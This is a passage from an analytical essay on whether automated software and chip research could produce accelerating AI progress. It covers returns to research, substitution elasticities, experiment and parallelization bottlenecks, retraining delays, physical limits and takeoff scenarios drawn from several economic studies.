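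In the table, AI and people each start with half of the work, and only the amount of AI labour grows. The automation share f is the percentage by which another 1% of AI labour raises research effort, and the last column gives its value at θ = 0.5.

| AI labour | Research effort, θ = 2 | θ = 1 | θ = 0.5 | f at θ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 2.3 | 2 | 1.6 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 4.3 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 0.09 |
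| 100 | 30 | 10 | 2.0 | 0.01 |

If θ is below 1 and AI never learns to do more of the tasks, growth eventually slows however high the returns to research are. At θ = 0.5, research effort can never more than double. With chip returns of 5, the hardware loop starts at 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, far above the threshold of 1, but falls below it once AI labour has grown more than fourfold. With returns of 50, it would fall below 1 after AI labour had grown about 49-fold. A second loop doesn't prevent the slowdown if the same thing happens in both fields.

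Continued automation can remove this limit. According to a 2026 working paper by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, automation is fast enough if each 1% rise in AI labour relative to human labour automates at least (1 − θ)% of the tasks that people still do. Research effort then eventually grows in proportion to AI labour, as it would under full automation, and the sum of the returns again determines whether growth speeds up.

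The formula comes from a ceiling on research effort. With unlimited AI labour, Tadepalli shows, research effort can be no higher than:

human labour / (share of tasks left to people)^(1/(1−θ))

At θ = 0.5, halving the share of tasks left to people raises this ceiling fourfold. The ceiling has to double whenever AI labour doubles, which means cutting that share by 29% each time at θ = 0.5, or by 38% at θ = 0.3. If people do 40% of the tasks in a field and AI labour then grows 100-fold, their share would have to fall to 4% at θ = 0.5, or 1.6% at θ = 0.3.

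Slower automation can still be enough if returns are high. If each 1% of extra AI labour automates only m% of the remaining tasks, research effort rises by m/(1−θ)% in the long run, and this ratio replaces f in the sum. For example, m = 0.15 and θ = 0.5 give a ratio of 0.3. With software returns of 1 and chip returns of 3, the sum would be 0.3 × (1 + 3) = 1.2, which is above the threshold even though automation proceeds at less than a third of the sufficient speed.

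### How fast AI is taking over research tasks

Tadepalli uses a measure called the time horizon to estimate how quickly software research is automated. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, records how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. This length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth to better software and the rest to more compute.

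The share of research tasks that a longer horizon automates depends on how much of the work consists of long tasks. Tadepalli calculates from the lengths of METR's 96 tasks that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work people still do. For example, if people did 10% of the work when AI could handle tasks of up to 8 hours, they would do about 4% once it could handle tasks of up to 16 hours.

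On these figures, a year of software progress makes AI labour about 2.5 times as plentiful on the same chips and cuts the share of work left to people by 69%. A 30% cut would be enough at θ = 0.61, the value Tadepalli takes from Epoch AI's GATE model. Even at θ = 0, where AI labour can't replace human labour at all on the remaining tasks, a 60% cut would be enough.

Human tasks don't look like the main obstacle in software. In Tadepalli's simulations, software alone produced an explosion in 49% of cases. Slow automation alone prevented one in 7% of cases, and slow efficiency gains alone prevented one in 37%. Learning the exact value of θ would remove only about 2% of the uncertainty over whether an explosion occurs. Tadepalli cautions that the 49% is not a probability, because it depends on input ranges chosen to cover the published evidence.

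The calculation treats length as the only thing that makes a task hard for AI, but choosing a hypothesis may take an expert one minute and still be beyond a model that can write code for days. A model that succeeds half the time also needs someone to check its work. The 60% figure is uncertain too. At the low end of Tadepalli's range, a year of progress would cut the remaining work by only 37%. That is enough at θ = 0.61 but not at θ = 0.3, where the required cut is 48%.

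METR's tasks also involve software, so they provide little evidence about chips. Chan and colleagues accept that fast enough automation in both fields could in principle overcome hard-to-automate tasks, but they note that nobody has data on which tasks will stay difficult or how much those tasks would limit progress. Both may well differ between the two fields. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, argues that AI's effect on any field depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them and how strong the bottlenecks are.

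### The weak-links argument

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, argue that human tasks will hold growth back for a long time. They set θ at 0.3 and treat tasks as links in a chain, where output depends mostly on the weakest ones. Software is about 2% of US GDP. If AI could do all of that work with infinite productivity, GDP would rise by only about 2% at θ = 0.5, and by less at θ = 0.3. Doing the same for all cognitive work, which they put at a third of GDP, would raise output by less than 20%.

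The same formula gives a rather low limit for research. If AI did 80% of the tasks in a field instantly and for free, research effort would only double at θ = 0.3, assuming people stayed on their old tasks. But researchers who no longer have to write code can spend that time on whatever AI can't do, which raises the limit to tenfold.

| Share of tasks AI does instantly | θ = 0.3, people keep their old tasks | θ = 0.3, people move to the remaining tasks | θ = 0.5, people move |
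|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.1× | 1.5× | 1.8× |
| 80% | 2.0× | 10× | 25× |
| 95% | 3.6× | 72× | 400× |
| 99% | 7.2× | 720× | 10,000× |

These are one-off gains, and they assume that people can do any of the remaining tasks equally well. A programmer may not be much help in a chip laboratory, so if θ is 0.3, the true figure for a given share probably lies between the second and third columns.

Jones and Tonetti also simulate an economy in which AI gradually automates both production and research. If machines keep improving at the pace typical of US business since 1950, annual growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If the whole economy instead behaves like the computer industry, incomes become infinite around 2060, but only once AI has taken over the last human tasks. If a few per cent of tasks always need people, growth eventually settles at the rate at which people improve, which Jones and Tonetti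 assume is 0.5% a year.

High returns to research don't prevent the delay. In the computer-industry version, the parameters imply that machine productivity doubles about 3.3 times each time cumulative research doubles, which is close to the estimate of 3 for chips when only cognitive labour is counted. The explosion still takes decades in this version.

The dates don't carry over to AI research. Machines in that version initially improve by 10% a year, while GPU computation per dollar has grown by 28% a year and software efficiency has roughly tripled. Jones and Tonetti's examples of lasting human tasks, such as running a kindergarten class or rewiring an old building, also have no obvious counterpart in software research. Chip research involves more hands-on work, so a permanent weak link is easier to imagine there.

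Jones and Tonetti's history does support the view that automation has to keep advancing. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but existing machines had kept getting better, at least 87% of the productivity growth in US business up to 2023 would not have happened. The evidence is thin, though, because they asked ChatGPT which tasks firms had automated and when, a measurement they call "heroic". If the true rate of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the minimum gap between how fast machines and people improve falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

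### Can AI labour replace experiments?

A good researcher can sometimes learn more from one well-designed experiment than a careless one learns from ten. But an idea that works on a small model may fail on a large one, and the only sure way to find out is to test it at large scale. Whether more AI labour can make up for a shortage of experiments therefore depends on another elasticity of substitution, between labour and compute.

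In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu estimate this elasticity from AI companies' purchases. Between 2014 and 2024, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. A company that can easily replace researchers with compute should then use far more compute per researcher. If the price of compute relative to wages halves, θ is 2 for a company that responds by using four times as much compute per researcher, and 0.5 for one that uses only 1.4 times as much.

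The data are 27 annual observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. The first estimate of θ is 2.58, so labour and compute substitute easily for each other. At that value, the software loop has the usual threshold of 1 when the stock of chips is fixed.

Whitfill and Wu then consider the possibility that researchers need experiments nearly as large as the largest models. As those models grew, each such experiment became more expensive relative to wages, yet companies kept spending a larger share of their budgets on compute, which suggests that they couldn't do without the experiments. The second estimate of θ is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If θ is zero, extra labour adds nothing without extra experiments, and software alone could cause an intelligence explosion only if ideas became easier to find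 as the technology advanced. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible.

The two estimates are hard to choose between. The first has better data behind it, but if it were right, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the result, and the result changed a great deal. The first estimate is also less stable than it seems. It falls to 1.49 with data from 2020 onwards, and below 1, to 0.89, when Whitfill and Wu calculate compute prices differently.

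The second estimate depends on a very rough assumption. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for each company's research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. This keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant. If experiments had limited progress and their number never grew, software progress should have slowed as ideas got harder to find, but Cunningham and colleagues describe it as smooth and steady. The most likely explanations are that companies ran more experiments than the ratio implies or learned more from small ones.

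Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call these findings inconclusive and suggest better tests. A company could randomly vary the labour and experiment compute its research teams get, and could save money by varying AI labour instead of human labour. It could also ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If managers expected gains of 10% from more researchers, 20% from more compute and 90% from both, each input would clearly be more useful with more of the other.

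Better use of small experiments could ease the limit that compute places on research. If experiments at a thousandth of full scale give reliable results, a company can run a thousand of them with the compute needed for one full-scale experiment. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and that more research could plausibly improve these methods. A single improvement would give only a one-off boost, but if AI researchers kept getting better at extrapolating, their labour would be replacing experiment compute.

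### If only better chips supply more experiments

If the second estimate is right and experiments alone limit software research, better algorithms don't speed it up. Whitfill and Wu point out that algorithmic progress makes experiments and the largest training runs more efficient by the same proportion, so a company can't run any more near-frontier experiments with the same compute. Better chips help if the company keeps its largest training runs the same size and spends the extra compute on more experiments.

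With a fixed number of chips, the number of experiments then grows as fast as chip quality. Let r_S be the number of times software efficiency doubles when the cumulative number of experiments doubles. On a steady path:

g_S = r_S × g_H

Chip research still benefits from both technologies, because better software and better chips both supply AI labour. If AI does all of it:

g_H = r_H × (g_S + g_H)

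Putting the first equation into the second gives g_H = r_H × (1 + r_S) × g_H, so the condition for sustained acceleration is:

r_H × (1 + r_S) > 1

With returns of 0.6 in each field, the left-hand side is 0.6 × 1.6 = 0.96, so the two loops now fall just short of the threshold, which they passed earlier with a sum of 1.2.

The larger change is that chip progress becomes necessary. Under the adding rule, software returns above 1 are enough even if chip returns are zero. Here, zero chip returns make the left-hand side zero, however high the software returns are.

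| Software returns | Chip returns needed, adding rule | Chip returns needed if only chips supply experiments |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| 1 | any above zero | 0.50 |
| 1.2 | none | 0.45 |
| 2 | none | 0.33 |
| 3.6 | none | 0.22 |

The requirement is still well below the estimate of about 3 for chips. With Ho and Whitfill's OpenAI figure of 0.96 for software, chip returns have to exceed 0.51 if labour can't replace experiments at all, which is close to the earlier result of about 0.42 when labour could partly replace them. A shortage of experiments is therefore a strong objection to an explosion in software alone but a much weaker one to an explosion that includes chips.

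When experiments limit software research, whether the two loops exceed the threshold depends on AI's share of chip research but not on its share of software research. More AI labour in software wouldn't produce more experiments. If software returns are 1, AI would have to do more than 10% of chip research with chip returns of 5, or more than 17% with chip returns of 3. Each figure is half what the hardware loop would need alone, because every improvement in chips brings an equal improvement in software.

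However, companies might use better chips for larger training runs instead of more experiments. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. If a company keeps using better chips this way, the number of near-frontier experiments stays the same and software progress fades as ideas get harder to find. An intelligence explosion would then require chip returns to exceed 1 without help from software.

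### If physical tests limit chip research

Chip research also needs experiments. Engineers have to make and measure test chips, which takes laboratories, materials and machines. Reducing the returns to chip research from 5 to 3, to reflect cognitive labour's 60% share of research inputs, assumes that the elasticity of substitution (θ) between cognitive labour and equipment is 1. If θ is 0.5, even unlimited cognitive labour would make chip research at most 2.5 times as productive with the same equipment. If θ is 0.3, the limit is 1.5 times.

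Near that limit, better software and better chips no longer speed up chip research, so the hardware feedback loop stops. Chips then improve only as fast as firms add test equipment. Better chips still help software researchers by making AI labour more plentiful, but software would have to cross the threshold by itself to sustain acceleration.

If software research also depends on experiments, no feedback is left in either field. More test equipment leads to better chips, better chips allow more software experiments, and those experiments lead to better software, but neither the chips nor the software leads to more test equipment. Progress could be fast while investment grows quickly, but couldn't keep accelerating unless investment did too.

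| Where AI labour can replace experiments | Condition for acceleration with full automation |
|---|---|
| Both fields | r_S + r_H > 1 |
| Chip research only | r_H × (1 + r_S) > 1 |
| Software research only | r_S > 1 |
| Neither field | No returns are high enough |

The last row is an extreme case. Engineers already simulate chips before making them, and more computation allows more detailed simulations, so AI labour and compute can replace some physical tests. This is probably easier in design than in manufacturing research, where the behaviour of a new material or process may be hard to predict. AI can also earn money for more laboratories, or operate robots that build them, but those effects belong to separate feedback loops through the economy and physical production.

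Between the extremes, the limit may not matter for a long time. If chip research could become only 2.5 times as productive, it would reach the limit quickly. But if θ is just below 1, say 0.9, the same formula gives a limit of about 3,800 times. In these equations, a measured elasticity slightly below 1 would rule out endless acceleration but still allow a very large acceleration.

### Work that has to happen in sequence

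Even if AI could do every task and experiments were plentiful, some research steps would have to wait for others. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) notes that a second identical factory doubles the output of goods, whereas a second research team doing the same work as the first adds no discoveries. More researchers speed up progress only if someone can divide the work into different useful parts and combine the results.

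The exponent λ already allows for some wasted effort, but it doesn't cap the speed of progress. At λ = 0.5, a million times as many researchers still make progress a thousand times as fast. Trammell finds this implausible and gives the example of a factory that makes robots. However many engineers join the team, they can't double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds.

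Trammell uses "parallelization technology" to mean the tools and methods that let researchers work at the same time. An accurate simulator of the robot factory would be one example, since engineers could test many changes at once. Another is Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of AI agents. Useful research effort is then either the research inputs available or the amount this technology can put to use, whichever is smaller. There have mostly been too few human researchers to reach this limit, so historical data show little about where it is.

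The outcome depends on how fast the limit rises, and Trammell distinguishes three cases:

- If it rises at least as fast as research inputs, the usual threshold applies.
- If it rises more slowly than research inputs but faster than the technology itself, growth still explodes, but later.
- If it rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

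This fits into the two-loop model with one more number. Suppose each doubling of effective compute raises the limit in both fields by p doublings, with p below 1. Once AI labour reaches the limit, research effort grows only p times as fast as AI labour, and with full automation the condition becomes:

p × (r_S + r_H) > 1

With returns of 0.6 in each field, p has to exceed 0.83, so even slightly slow progress in coordination would stop the acceleration. With software returns of 1 and chip returns of 3, p only has to exceed 0.25. High chip returns therefore help a lot against this limit as long as the limit keeps rising, but they don't help if it stays fixed.

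Trammell identifies two sources of the limit in AI research. One is that many computations depend on the result of an earlier one. A company with more chips can run more experiments at once, but only technological advances, such as chips that run faster, shorten each experiment. The choice of measure for chip progress therefore matters. If a new chip costs half as much and runs at the same speed, computation per dollar doubles, but a long experiment takes just as long.

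The other source is coordination. A million AI researchers have to avoid repeating each other's work, learn from each other's results and spread themselves across promising ideas. AI systems have some clear advantages here, because new copies start with everything the original knows and can share code and experiment logs without years of training. Trammell expects these advantages to bring a large one-time jump in how many researchers can usefully work at once, but not to remove the limit.

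*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) goes further, arguing that new insights come one after another, so adding more AI agents doesn't produce them any faster. Faster thinking would, because an AI that thinks 100 times as fast as a person could do a year of such work in less than four days. This makes the speed of AI researchers more important than their number. But the argument relies on a model in which novel work can't run in parallel, and some new ideas surely come from trying many approaches at once.

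AI could also speed up research in ways that don't depend on the number of researchers. Trammell mentions that AI systems may develop better judgement about which experiments to run, and that they presumably won't leave to found competing companies. Developers might also make them think in more varied ways. At present, copies of one model tend to share biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

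Nobody has measured p, but Trammell proposes an experiment that would help to estimate it. Researchers would give teams of AI agents a well-defined problem, such as training the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently, and compare how far teams of different sizes get in a fixed time. Keeping the time fixed helps to separate the losses from working in parallel from the growing difficulty of finding ideas. At some team size, extra agents would mostly duplicate or interfere with each other's work. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how much the tools change that size.

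A test like this would be more informative about software than about chips. Agents can train NanoGPT many times in a day, while each round of chip research may include making and measuring a physical device. Even if coordination tools let ten times as many agents work usefully on NanoGPT, they could help a chip laboratory much less.

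## Delays, physical limits and the speed of takeoff

If the returns of the two loops sum to more than 1, AI progress can keep accelerating, but the sum doesn't determine when the acceleration would become visible or how far it would go. When it becomes visible depends on how fast progress is at the start and how long each improvement takes to reach the AI researchers who benefit from it. How far it goes depends on how much software and chips can still improve. The two loops differ greatly in both respects, so it matters which one contributes more to the sum.

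### How long an improvement takes to arrive

Training a leading AI model takes about three months, which Forethought considers the main delay in the software loop. Changes to a finished model, such as fine-tuning, can take only days. Manufacturers need many months to bring a new chip technology into their factories and then produce a stock of chips. Building a new factory takes years.

The delay for chips depends on the kind of improvement. Manufacturers can often start printing a new NVIDIA design straight away. An advance at ASML takes longer, because new lithography machines have to be built and installed. Advances in basic materials science can take much longer to improve chips. Forethought doesn't expect the slowest steps to hold back the whole loop, because it thinks chip design and ASML's research contribute more to progress than materials science does, and because early gains in AI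 should help shorten later delays.

Once ready, software improvements also take effect sooner than hardware improvements. A company can run a better algorithm on every chip it owns, but it has to install new chips to benefit from a better chip design. If it replaces a quarter of its chips each year with a design that is twice as good, its computing power rises by only 25% in the first year and takes four years to double. The wait is shorter when companies are buying chips quickly. The world's stock of AI compute is doubling every seven months, so at least half of the computing power in use comes from chips less than seven months old.

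This lag affects the timing but not the threshold. Suppose the newest chips improve at a continuous rate of 28% a year and companies steadily replace a quarter of their stock each year. The average chip in use then settles at 47% of the quality of the newest. Because that ratio stays the same, the average chip also improves by 28% a year, and the steady-path equations behind the adding rule still hold. Similarly, a fixed production delay, such as a year, makes the chips in use worse by a constant factor but doesn't change how fast they improve.

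The average chip in use lags further behind the newest chips as progress speeds up. If the newest chips improved by 100% a year, the average chip in use would fall to 20% of their quality. An intelligence explosion that relied on chips would therefore build up more slowly than in a model where everyone always has the latest ones.

### Two years without better chips

Delays can make software progress slow down even when the two loops together are well above the threshold. Suppose AI does all the research in both fields, with returns of 0.8 for software and 3 for chips, for a sum of 3.8. Software efficiency is growing at a continuous rate of 110% a year, so it triples annually. For software, λ is 0.8 and β is 1.

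The first column of growth rates below assumes that the stock of computing power stays fixed until the new chips arrive. The second assumes that the stock grows by 37% a year from other causes, such as purchases of existing designs.

| Year | Software growth, fixed compute | Software growth, compute growing 37% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 110% | 110% |
| 1 | 90% | 118% |
| 2 | 76% | 124% |
| 5 | 52% | 137% |

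With fixed compute, software growth falls to about 76% after two years. The chip loop is strong, but its improvements haven't reached the data centres yet, so growth depends on the software loop alone, which has returns of 0.8, below the threshold of 1. With compute growing by 37% a year, software growth rises towards 148%, because a loop with returns of 0.8 multiplies outside growth by 0.8/0.2, or 4.

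If the new chips arrive after two years and computing power then grows by 100% a year, software growth returns to its original 110% in about seven months and reaches 138% within a year. The earlier slowdown therefore doesn't rule out an explosion.

The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. In the right-hand column, software progress accelerates for years. But if AI did no chip research, the sum would be only 0.8, and the acceleration would depend entirely on people continuing to buy chips.

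### Training time and other minimum delays

Training time delays even the software loop, and better algorithms don't automatically remove that delay. If each new generation of AI takes three months to train, a company might have to wait that long for each round of gains, however quickly its AI researchers work.

Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concludes that retraining would slow the acceleration but not stop it. A company can use some of its efficiency gains to shorten training runs. If an algorithm is twice as efficient, the company can train an equally capable model with half the computation, and so in half the time, provided the work divides well among its chips.

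Forethought estimates that software has to double about five times before the pace of software research doubles. For the whole cycle to run twice as fast, the company also has to halve the time it takes to retrain its models, which requires one more doubling. Acceleration therefore takes six doublings instead of five, or about 20% longer. The delay is proportionally larger if progress would otherwise accelerate very quickly. If one doubling were enough to double the pace of research, retraining would raise the requirement to two.

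That estimate assumes that automation is gradual and that training runs have already become shorter by the time AI takes over the research. Forethought also modelled sudden automation, with software already doubling about once a month and training runs still taking 100 days. In one case, retraining lengthened the time to infinite capability from 5 months to 16, or to 10 with 30-day training runs. Improvements that don't require a new model, such as better tools or ways to run the model with less compute, could lower both figures.

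Chip firms have a harder time making this trade. A better algorithm can shorten the next training run directly, but it doesn't make a lithography machine arrive sooner. AI would have to find faster ways to build and install the machines, and they would take time to put into practice.

Ord calls the time a feedback loop takes to complete one cycle its generation time, and shows that it limits the effect of feedback, however strong. In Ray Solomonoff's model of AI labour speeding up Moore's law, every doubling of computing speed halves the time to the next. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year and the third six months, so infinitely many doublings would occur within four years. But if no doubling can take less than six months, only four occur in that time, making computers 16 times as fast. Their speed then quadruples every year, a rapid but constant growth rate.

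If each round of improvement takes a fixed time, growth can still be faster than exponential, as long as each round brings a larger percentage improvement than the last. But it cannot reach infinity at a finite date, because only finitely many rounds fit into any finite period. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that the time per round could shrink to zero. Some loops take seconds, such as an AI rewriting the software tools around itself, but they cover only a small part of what makes AI better. Others could take decades, such as developing a successor to the extreme ultraviolet lithography that prints today's most advanced chips.

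Ord therefore considers it plausible that progress would accelerate as AI replaced slower human work, settle at a much faster exponential rate, and finally level off. A sum above 1 would describe the acceleration fairly well but give little information about the top speed. Forethought guesses that, at the theoretical maximum, effective compute could double every day or so, about 100 times as fast as in recent years. It reasons that developers could implement and test some changes to a finished model within a day. Those changes would eventually run out, and training time would then limit the speed of progress again.

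### Simulated dates

Davidson and colleagues simulated how long growth would take to reach infinity at different levels of automation. The "other sectors" in the table are chip research, general research and the production of goods and services. The third column applies their condition for explosive growth to each case, with returns of 1 for software research and 5 for chip research.

| Software research automated | Other sectors automated | Sum of all feedback | Years to infinity |
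|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 1.33 | 6 |
| 80% | 5% | 1.13 | 16 |
| 15% | 15% | 1.13 | 16 |
| 20% | 20% | 1.51 | 9 |

In both cases with a sum of 1.13, growth takes 16 years to reach infinity, even though AI does more than five times as much of the software research in one as in the other. That fits the idea that the sum matters more than either loop alone. But the case with the highest sum, 1.51, takes nine years, while the case with a sum of 1.33 takes six.

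The likely reason is that software starts out improving much faster than chips. The difficulty of finding improvements also rises more slowly for chips, which gives them high returns but makes their growth rate slower to respond. With λ = 1, β is 0.2 for chips with returns of 5 and 1 for software with returns of 1. If each technology is considered on its own, the same margin above the threshold then produces a fifth as much acceleration per doubling in chips as in software. A high sum can therefore still lead to a later explosion if it comes mostly from chips.

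Chips still matter in the six-year case. With software returns of exactly 1, fully automating software research would by itself produce only steady growth. Automating 5% of chip research contributes 0.25 of the 0.33 by which the sum exceeds the threshold.

These dates depend on strong assumptions. They are counted from when AI reaches the stated shares of the work, which then stay constant. Companies replace all their hardware in every period, so there is no wait for better chips to spread. Returns never fall, and no physical limit stops growth before it becomes infinite. A delay of a year or so in introducing new chips would probably push the six-year date back without ruling out the explosion, since six years is long enough for several generations of chips. Lower software returns would matter more. If they were 0.5 instead of 1, the sum in the first row would be 0.83 and there would be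 no explosion.

### How fast software could go first

Chan and colleagues (September 2026) concentrate on software because its improvements take effect sooner. They argue that AI is quickly getting better at software research and that a company can use an improved model in its research almost immediately, whereas hardware improvements typically depend on years-long manufacturing and construction cycles. They define an intelligence explosion as compressing years of progress into months or less, so new chips could contribute little during its first few months.

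Their estimate that fully automated software research would become ten times faster in about 17 months follows from the averages of Ho and Whitfill's estimates, 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. With a difference of 0.39 between the two, each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the last, and the growth rate becomes ten times as high after about 8.5 doublings. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is the recent pace, and nine doublings take:

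4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

At that point, software would improve as much in about five weeks as it does in a year at today's pace. This result holds only if returns stay in the estimated range of 1.2 to 1.9 and no other bottleneck emerges. Both conditions are doubtful with a fixed stock of chips, since part of the measured return came from growth in compute.

The case for concentrating on software gets much weaker as its returns approach 1. With λ = 1 and returns of 1.1, the same calculation gives about five and a half years for a tenfold increase in pace, which is long enough for new chips to arrive and change the outcome. That increase would also take nearly 37 doublings of software efficiency, and software might reach its limits before then.

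Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, reach similar speeds with a different method. They imagine an AI company that replaces each of its human researchers with 30 AI systems of equal ability that think 30 times as fast. In their median estimate, this immediately makes software progress 8 times faster, with a range of 2 to 32. They hold compute fixed and use their own estimate of software returns, which has a median of 1.2.

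Across simulations covering these ranges, they find about a 60% chance of fitting more than three years of recent AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten. Since they assume software has supplied half of recent progress, three years of total progress in one year means six years of software progress. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the exact numbers.

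Most of this speed comes from the initial jump. Davidson and Houlden assume, at the median, that AI labour accounts for half of research input and that λ is 0.6. At returns of 1.2, each doubling of software would then take about 97% as long as the last, so the pace would double only after 20 doublings of software, whereas the initial jump is eightfold. Chan and colleagues, by contrast, start at today's pace and get the whole tenfold increase from acceleration. If Davidson and Houlden are right about the jump, a fast start doesn't require a sum above 1.

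### How much room is left

Acceleration cannot continue once software and chips are near their physical limits. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates that software is about 12 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) from those limits and chip technology about 6.

Forethought's estimate of how far software can improve starts by comparing AI training with human learning. Forethought puts the computation a human brain does over a lifetime of learning at about 10^24 operations. Writing before GPT-6 existed, it assumed that training GPT-6 would take 10^29. If the model's operations were about as useful as the brain's, AI training would be 100,000 times less efficient than human learning, which leaves room for five orders of magnitude of improvement.

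Human learning is probably far from the limit too. People spend only a small part of their lives studying what they need for their work, and much of the material is poor. Davidson and Houlden also suggest that the brain learns from far too little data for its size, judged by the rule AI developers use to balance a model's size against its data. The brain has about 10^14 synapses but, by their rough count, takes in only about 10^9 pieces of data in 30 years. The rule may not apply to brains, however. Evolution may also have missed better learning algorithms. These possible gains add another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude, for a total of 9 to 15, with a midpoint of 12. Davidson and Houlden use a range of 6 to 16. These figures involve a lot of guesswork, and nobody knows whether an algorithm close to the limit exists or could be found.

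The energy efficiency of chips has a firmer limit. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit of information, which allows at most about 3 × 10^20 erasures per joule. Forethought assumes about 10 erasures per operation, so the maximum is 3 × 10^19 operations per joule. Today's chips perform about 10^13, leaving room for about six and a half orders of magnitude of improvement. Current chip designs could provide only about two of those (a 200-fold improvement), and the rest would require a new kind of chip. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, might go beyond this limit.

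These limits apply to computation per joule, while the hardware loop depends on computation per dollar. Chips could become cheaper to make without using less energy, so the hardware loop might improve computation per dollar a little further than the estimate suggests. Eventually, though, energy would make up most of the cost of computation.

Together, the two estimates leave room for effective compute to grow by about 18 orders of magnitude, equivalent to about 18 years of progress at the recent pace of roughly tenfold a year. Forethought compares the software part to about four jumps as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and the chip part to about two more.

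### When the sum falls below 1 again

Returns would probably decline long before either technology reached its limit. Davidson and Houlden model this by subtracting the same amount from r each time software doubles, so that r reaches zero at the limit. If r for software starts at 1.2 and there are 12 orders of magnitude of room, r falls by 0.1 with each tenfold improvement. Software alone would then drop below the threshold of 1 after a 100-fold improvement, with 10 orders of magnitude of room left.

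Feedback from chips would keep the combined returns above 1 for longer. The table shows how much software could improve before they fell to 1, assuming the contribution from chips stayed constant and arrived without delay.

| Contribution from chips (f_H × r_H) | Sum at the start | Software improvement before the sum falls to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 100-fold |
| 0.1 | 1.3 | 1,000-fold |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 100,000-fold |
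| 0.5 | 1.7 | 10 million-fold |

If chip returns are 3, AI would have to do only a tenth of chip research to contribute 0.3 to the combined returns. A modest contribution from chips could make an explosion go a thousand times further, so the combined returns would matter even if software returns were above 1 and software could start an explosion by itself.

The contribution from chips would also fall over time. If fully automated chip research started with returns of 3, and these fell in a straight line to zero over six orders of magnitude of improvement in chips, the hardware loop alone would stay above the threshold for the first four. If nobody found a successor to current chip designs, it would stay above the threshold for only about 1.3 orders of magnitude, or a 20-fold improvement.

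The same rule weakens Chan and colleagues' result. With their values of λ and β, but returns that fall steadily to zero over 12 orders of magnitude, the pace of software progress would peak at about six times the starting pace. With 16 orders of magnitude, it would just about reach ten times. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that assuming a steady decline could be too pessimistic or too optimistic. Returns might stay high until software was close to its limit, or they might collapse early if ideas for improving the current approach to AI ran out.

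### Software first, or hardware to the rescue

Forethought describes three kinds of intelligence explosion. A software explosion needs only better software, an AI-technology explosion needs both software and chip research, and a full-stack explosion also needs robots that build chip factories. Even if AI took over software and chip research at the same time, a software explosion would come first because its feedback loop is shorter.

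Forethought considers three scenarios fairly plausible:

- **Gradual:** Software and chip research together are too weak to sustain acceleration. Growth takes off only once robots are also building factories. It starts at about the pace of 2020 to 2024, because of the long delays, but eventually becomes extremely fast.
- **Bumpy:** Software improves rapidly by about three orders of magnitude and then slows down. Later, better chips, more factories or both start a second acceleration, which is slow at first.
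- **Rapid:** Software improves by six orders of magnitude or more within months. The resulting AI shortens the delays in making chips and building factories, so hardware takes over before software has noticeably slowed.

The gradual scenario shows that an explosion is still possible when two loops sum to less than 1, if a third can make up the difference. In the bumpy scenario, the two-loop sum might stay above 1 throughout, but progress would still slow for years because software had used up its easier gains before better chips arrived in large numbers.

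Chan and colleagues write that AI-driven hardware improvements could make an explosion "all the more likely". Their article and Forethought's analysis, both of which Tom Davidson worked on, differ mainly in emphasis. For the first year or two after full automation, software returns and the size of the initial speed-up probably matter most. Over five or ten years, chip returns matter much more, especially if software progress has stalled. The limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once could delay all of these scenarios, although Trammell still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion.

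Which loop drives the acceleration also affects who controls it. Most AI chips are in the United States, so Forethought expects a software explosion to happen there first, possibly inside a single company that pulls far ahead of its rivals. If progress also depends on better chips, the firms that design and make them gain influence, as do countries such as Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. A full-stack explosion would give an advantage to countries that can build factories and power plants quickly, which might include China and the Gulf states.
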